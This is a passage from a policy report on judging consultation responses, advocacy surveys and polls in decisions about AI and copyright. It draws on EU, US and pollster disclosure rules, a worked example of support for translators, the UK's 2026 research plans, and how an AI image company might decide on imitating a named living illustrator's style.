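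The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) is more detailed. It tells officials that respondents to a public consultation select themselves, and that officials who need representative views should use a sample survey such as Eurobarometer. It advises against weighting consultation responses, because officials rarely know enough about who replied. Ten or more identical responses suggest a campaign, the toolbox says, and officials should analyse these separately and publish how many there were. Under this guidance, the British government would have had to count the template replies to its copyright consultation.

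Separating out campaign responses can leave very few others. *Campaigns and Consultations*, from EIPA, a training institute for European officials, describes a consultation on corporate governance that drew 472,066 responses, of which only 855 came from outside campaigns.

The toolbox also calls it bad practice to report percentages for fewer than 100 answers. Under that rule, the Society of Authors would have reported "28 of 78" translators instead of 36%. The toolbox's "stakeholder credibility test" is less useful. It covers an organisation's age, expertise, representativeness, track record and reputation, but not who funds it or what it would gain. Because the test rates the organisation and not the survey, it would favour an old, respected union with a poor survey over a new group of freelancers with a good one.

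Guidance doesn't guarantee good practice. The European Court of Auditors found weaknesses in how the Commission processed and analysed consultation data, and found that it gave respondents too little feedback. When the Commission consulted on changing its better-regulation rules, most of the 286 responses asked it not to weaken consultations and impact assessments. A Euronews article (2026) called this "an important message from the European public", but the toolbox warns against treating consultation responses as the public's view.

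The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, has made recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) reports that the recommendations cover tools for blocking bots and removing duplicates, and encourage agencies to say which kinds of comment would help most. Telling commenters this could bring in better evidence, but it doesn't help an agency judge a survey attached to a comment.

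Pollsters' associations have the most useful rules on disclosure. The table compares the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) with the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*.

| What an official needs | AAPOR | British Polling Council |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | On release | On release |
| Original funder, if different | On release | Not listed |
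| Question wording | On release | Within two working days, or on request |
| How the pollster found respondents | On release | Within two working days, or on request |
| Number of people in each subgroup | Within 30 days of a request | Within two working days, or on request |
| Response rate | Data to calculate it, within 30 days of a request | Not listed |
| Results the sponsor held back | Dataset on request, normally within a year | If they cast doubt on the published results |

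The Council's last rule is valuable because it could require publication of an awkward answer that a client had left out of its press release. But a client could probably avoid the rule by hiring two polling companies and publishing only the better result. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) sets out the first part of the American code as a checklist. An official could send it to sponsors without rewording it, but would need to add the response rate, which matters most for a member survey.

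These rules do not cover most of the surveys in the copyright dispute, because the British Polling Council binds only its members and a union can write and send its own questionnaire. The Council has also ruled that the rules are meant for published figures from representative samples, which probably excludes a survey of volunteers. A government could fill the gap by refusing to cite any survey in an impact assessment until the sponsor has supplied the items in the third step. Even an organisation with little money could comply, since it already has the questionnaire and knows how many people replied.

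Officials now also need to ask how many respondents were human. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers always disclose this number, the tasks they gave to AI and how people checked the output.

### Deciding whether to help translators

Suppose ministers are considering a scheme for translators who lose work to AI. In this example all the figures are invented except those from the Society of Authors. The country has 3,000 translators. The scheme would cost £2 million to set up and £2,000 for each translator it helps, and each of them would end up £8,000 better off. If it helps n translators, it breaks even when

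8,000n = 2,000,000 + 2,000n

so n is about 333, or 11% of translators. The claim to test is therefore that more than 11% of translators have lost at least a quarter of their income to AI.

| | 5% have lost this much | 30% have lost this much |
|---|---|---|
| Translators helped | 150 | 900 |
| Cost | £2.3 million | £3.8 million |
| Benefit | £1.2 million | £7.2 million |
| Net result | £1.1 million loss | £3.4 million gain |
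| Decision | No separate scheme | Fund it, unless the money would do more good elsewhere |

If the figure were 5% rather than 30%, 150 translators would be affected instead of 900, but each would be in just as much trouble. Ministers could still help them by paying for places on existing training courses, which would avoid the £2 million set-up cost.

The union's survey is most useful for finding out what to measure. Some translators now correct machine drafts, and an official who did not know this might ask only about lost commissions. The official would then miss people who have as much work as before at half the pay.

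The survey also gives a first idea of the scale. For the true figure to be 11% rather than the Society's 36%, translators who had lost work would need to have been about 4.5 times as likely to reply as the others, which is a large difference but a possible one. A bigger problem is that the 36% could include translators who had lost only one small job and would not qualify for the scheme.

Officials need a random sample of translators. Britain has no compulsory register of translators, so officials would have to merge the membership lists of professional associations, unions and collecting societies and remove duplicates. A union that doesn't want to hand over names could number its members, let officials pick numbers at random, and forward the survey to those members itself. The lists should date from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so that they include people who have since left the trade.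 They would still miss translators who had never joined any of these organisations.

A survey may give officials a clear answer even if many people don't reply. Suppose they invite 500 people, 300 reply, and 90 of those (30%) have lost a quarter of their income to AI. Even if none of the other 200 had lost that much, the share would still be 18% of those invited, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Ministers could fund the scheme knowing that non-response had not produced the result.

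A figure of 5%, or 15 people, is less conclusive because the true share would pass 11% if about 41 of the 200 who did not reply had also lost that much. That would be 20% of them, four times the rate among those who replied. Officials could phone some of the 200 to find out whether this is likely.

Tax records cover people who ignore surveys. The tax authority could match the 2022 lists to its records and give officials only totals, so nobody else would see an individual's return. To allow for a weak economy, officials would compare translators with a similar group less exposed to AI, perhaps court interpreters. If 38% of translators and 12% of interpreters had lost a quarter of their income, the 26-point difference would roughly support a survey figure of 30%. If the shares were 16% and 12%, the 4-point difference would roughly support a figure of 5%. The comparison would understate the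 damage if interpreters had also lost work to AI, and tax returns arrive too late to show the most recent losses.

Publishers and translation agencies could supply the opposing figure, because they know how many commissions they gave to people in 2022 and how many they give now. Those counts are better evidence than their opinions about AI.

A deliberative poll could show whether people who understand the costs would spend £3.8 million on translators, on other workers who lose their jobs to AI, or on something else, but it can't improve any of these measurements. Translators should give evidence and answer questions, but organisers should not add extra translators to the sample, because it is meant to show what the public thinks. A separate poll would be extravagant for a scheme of this size, so the government could hold one on support for all trades that lose work to AI and use the result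 each time a new trade asks for help.

### The research Britain promised in March 2026

The UK government followed part of this procedure when it dropped its preferred copyright plan. It listed the gaps in its evidence and said it had commissioned research on how creative businesses license work to AI developers and use AI themselves. It also promised to study how copyright affects developers and to track AI adoption across the economy. But it did not say which findings would lead it to choose one option over another, so each side will be able to claim that the results support its position.

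Evidence on adoption has appeared fastest, though the headline figures look contradictory.

| Source | Who was counted | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government telephone survey | 3,500 businesses | February–May 2025 | 16% |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Businesses with ten or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) | 1,000 UK professionals | 2026 | 78% (generative AI) |

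Technopolis, one of the contractors, reports the 16% figure. The law firm CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) puts the ONS figure at 12% in late 2023. All three results could be right. The ONS survey took place a year after the telephone survey and left out the smallest firms, which use AI least. The telephone interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, and the UK government acknowledges this misses AI use the firm doesn't know about. The Copyright Licensing Agency's *78% of UK professionals now use generative AI at work* counts individual users instead of firms. The agency sells licences for copying at work, so it benefits if employers believe their staff use AI to copy published material. None of the three figures shows whether copyright law is slowing adoption.

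Much of the new evidence on licensing comes from rights holders. *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026), from the record companies' trade body BPI, predicts a boom if the government maintains intellectual property rights and requires more transparency from AI developers. Library Learning Space describes a report on British publishing predicting that all major academic publishers will be in the AI licensing market by the end of 2026. Record labels and publishers know which deals they have signed, so they are good sources on whether a market exists, but weaker ones on how a change in the law would affect it. Officials could ask both rights holders and AI developers, in confidence, for the number and value of their deals. The two sets of figures should roughly match, since both sides would be reporting the same deals.

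The culture department has commissioned at least two studies, though it is unclear how they relate to the promise made in March. One, by the industry body Creative UK, appeared in June. British Cinematographer's *New paper from Creative UK proposes solutions to “boost responsible AI adoption”* (2026) reports that the study covered 20 small and medium-sized businesses, including the animation studio Aardman. Interviews with 20 businesses can show why a studio hesitates to use AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many studios do.

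The other is a cost-benefit study of the four copyright options up to 2035, which the department commissioned in 2025. Towse, who had a minor role in it, doubts that the method can settle copyright policy. She writes that little is known about how copyright works in practice across the creative industries, which makes it hard to estimate who would lose from a change. She also criticises the government for projecting the AI sector's growth to 2030 from two years of data. The department does not appear to have published the study.

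Other promised work is late or unfinished. According to Wiggin, the March plans included a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in the autumn, and a review of how creators can control their works online. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, asked the government when it would publish the review and when it would start the consultation on digital replicas planned for the summer. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

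### A product rule at an AI company

An AI company can use the same steps. Suppose it sells an image generator and must decide whether users may type a living illustrator's name to get pictures in her style. Users, illustrators and the wider public can each answer a different part of the question.

| Group | What it can tell the company | How to ask | What it can't tell the company |
|---|---|---|---|
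| Users | Why they want a named style, and whether a general description would do | Interviews and a trial | Whether illustrators lose work |
| Illustrators | Whether clients use imitations, and which controls would work | Member surveys for examples, a random sample for prevalence | How much users value the feature |
| Wider public | Whether the feature seems fair, and what limits people want | A probability sample or deliberative poll | How often imitation happens |

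The company also holds evidence that nobody else has. It could use its records to publish how many requests name a living illustrator. It could also turn the feature off for a random 5% of users and see how many complain or leave. If hardly any do, the company can't claim that its customers need the feature. This trial would measure only how removing the feature affects users and the company, not whether the feature harms illustrators.

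The company should not control the agenda alone. An independent chair could run the process, and representatives of users and illustrators could each add a fixed number of proposals that the company can't veto. Removing the feature should always be one of the choices. If the company uses its own chatbot to interview people, it should publish the instructions it gave the chatbot, as AAPOR requires of its members.

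A company can bind itself by publishing a decision rule before it has any results. A deliberative poll of 500 participants has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so with a single cut-off at 50%, chance could decide a close result. The company could promise to require illustrators' permission if more than 60% of participants favour it, keep the feature if fewer than 40% do, and explain its choice if the result falls between. It could also give an auditor a sealed copy of its plans before the poll, for the auditor to publish after the decision. This would show whether the poll changed the plans without revealing them early to competitors.

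A published promise is still easy to break. The company could make it enforceable by writing it into a contract with an illustrators' organisation, which could sue if the company ignored the result. Few companies would go that far. A weaker option is to guarantee a reply, as the British government does for petitions with 10,000 signatures. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition for a law on disclosing training data, had 10,463 signatures when the page was recorded. The government had replied in August 2026, promising only to look at best practice as part of its existing review. The number of signatures is a reasonable test for which petitions get a reply, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what the government should say.

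### Cost, delay and disagreement

How much to spend on new research depends on how much a mistake would cost. In the translator example, suppose ministers think 5% and 30% are equally likely. If they fund the scheme at once, their expected gain is £1.15 million, the average of a £1.1 million loss and a £3.4 million gain. If they find out the true figure first and fund the scheme only if it is 30%, their expected gain is £1.7 million, half of £3.4 million. Reliable information is therefore worth up to £550,000, and a survey of 500 translators should cost much less. The same survey would be a waste for a scheme worth £50,000 in total.

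Delay can cost more than the survey. If waiting six months would reduce the scheme's benefits by a tenth, the expected loss is £360,000, and ministers should still wait for the £60,000 survey. If it would reduce them by a fifth, because translators would leave the trade for good, the expected loss is £720,000, and ministers should act at once. They could also start a small temporary fund during the survey. Interested organisations will sometimes ask for more research because delay suits them, so officials should set a deadline for deciding with whatever evidence they have.

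Officials who combine sources should report each result separately, because blending them into one number would hide real disagreement. Averaging the 28% and 62% support in two of the polls on California's SB 1047 gives 45%, which doesn't describe the answers to either poll's question. The European Commission's toolbox recommends reporting groups separately, and gives the example of a law that 74% of industry respondents but only 32% of citizens think is working. If nearly all translators want a support scheme and most participants in a deliberative poll would rather spend the money elsewhere, ministers should publish both results and explain which they followed.
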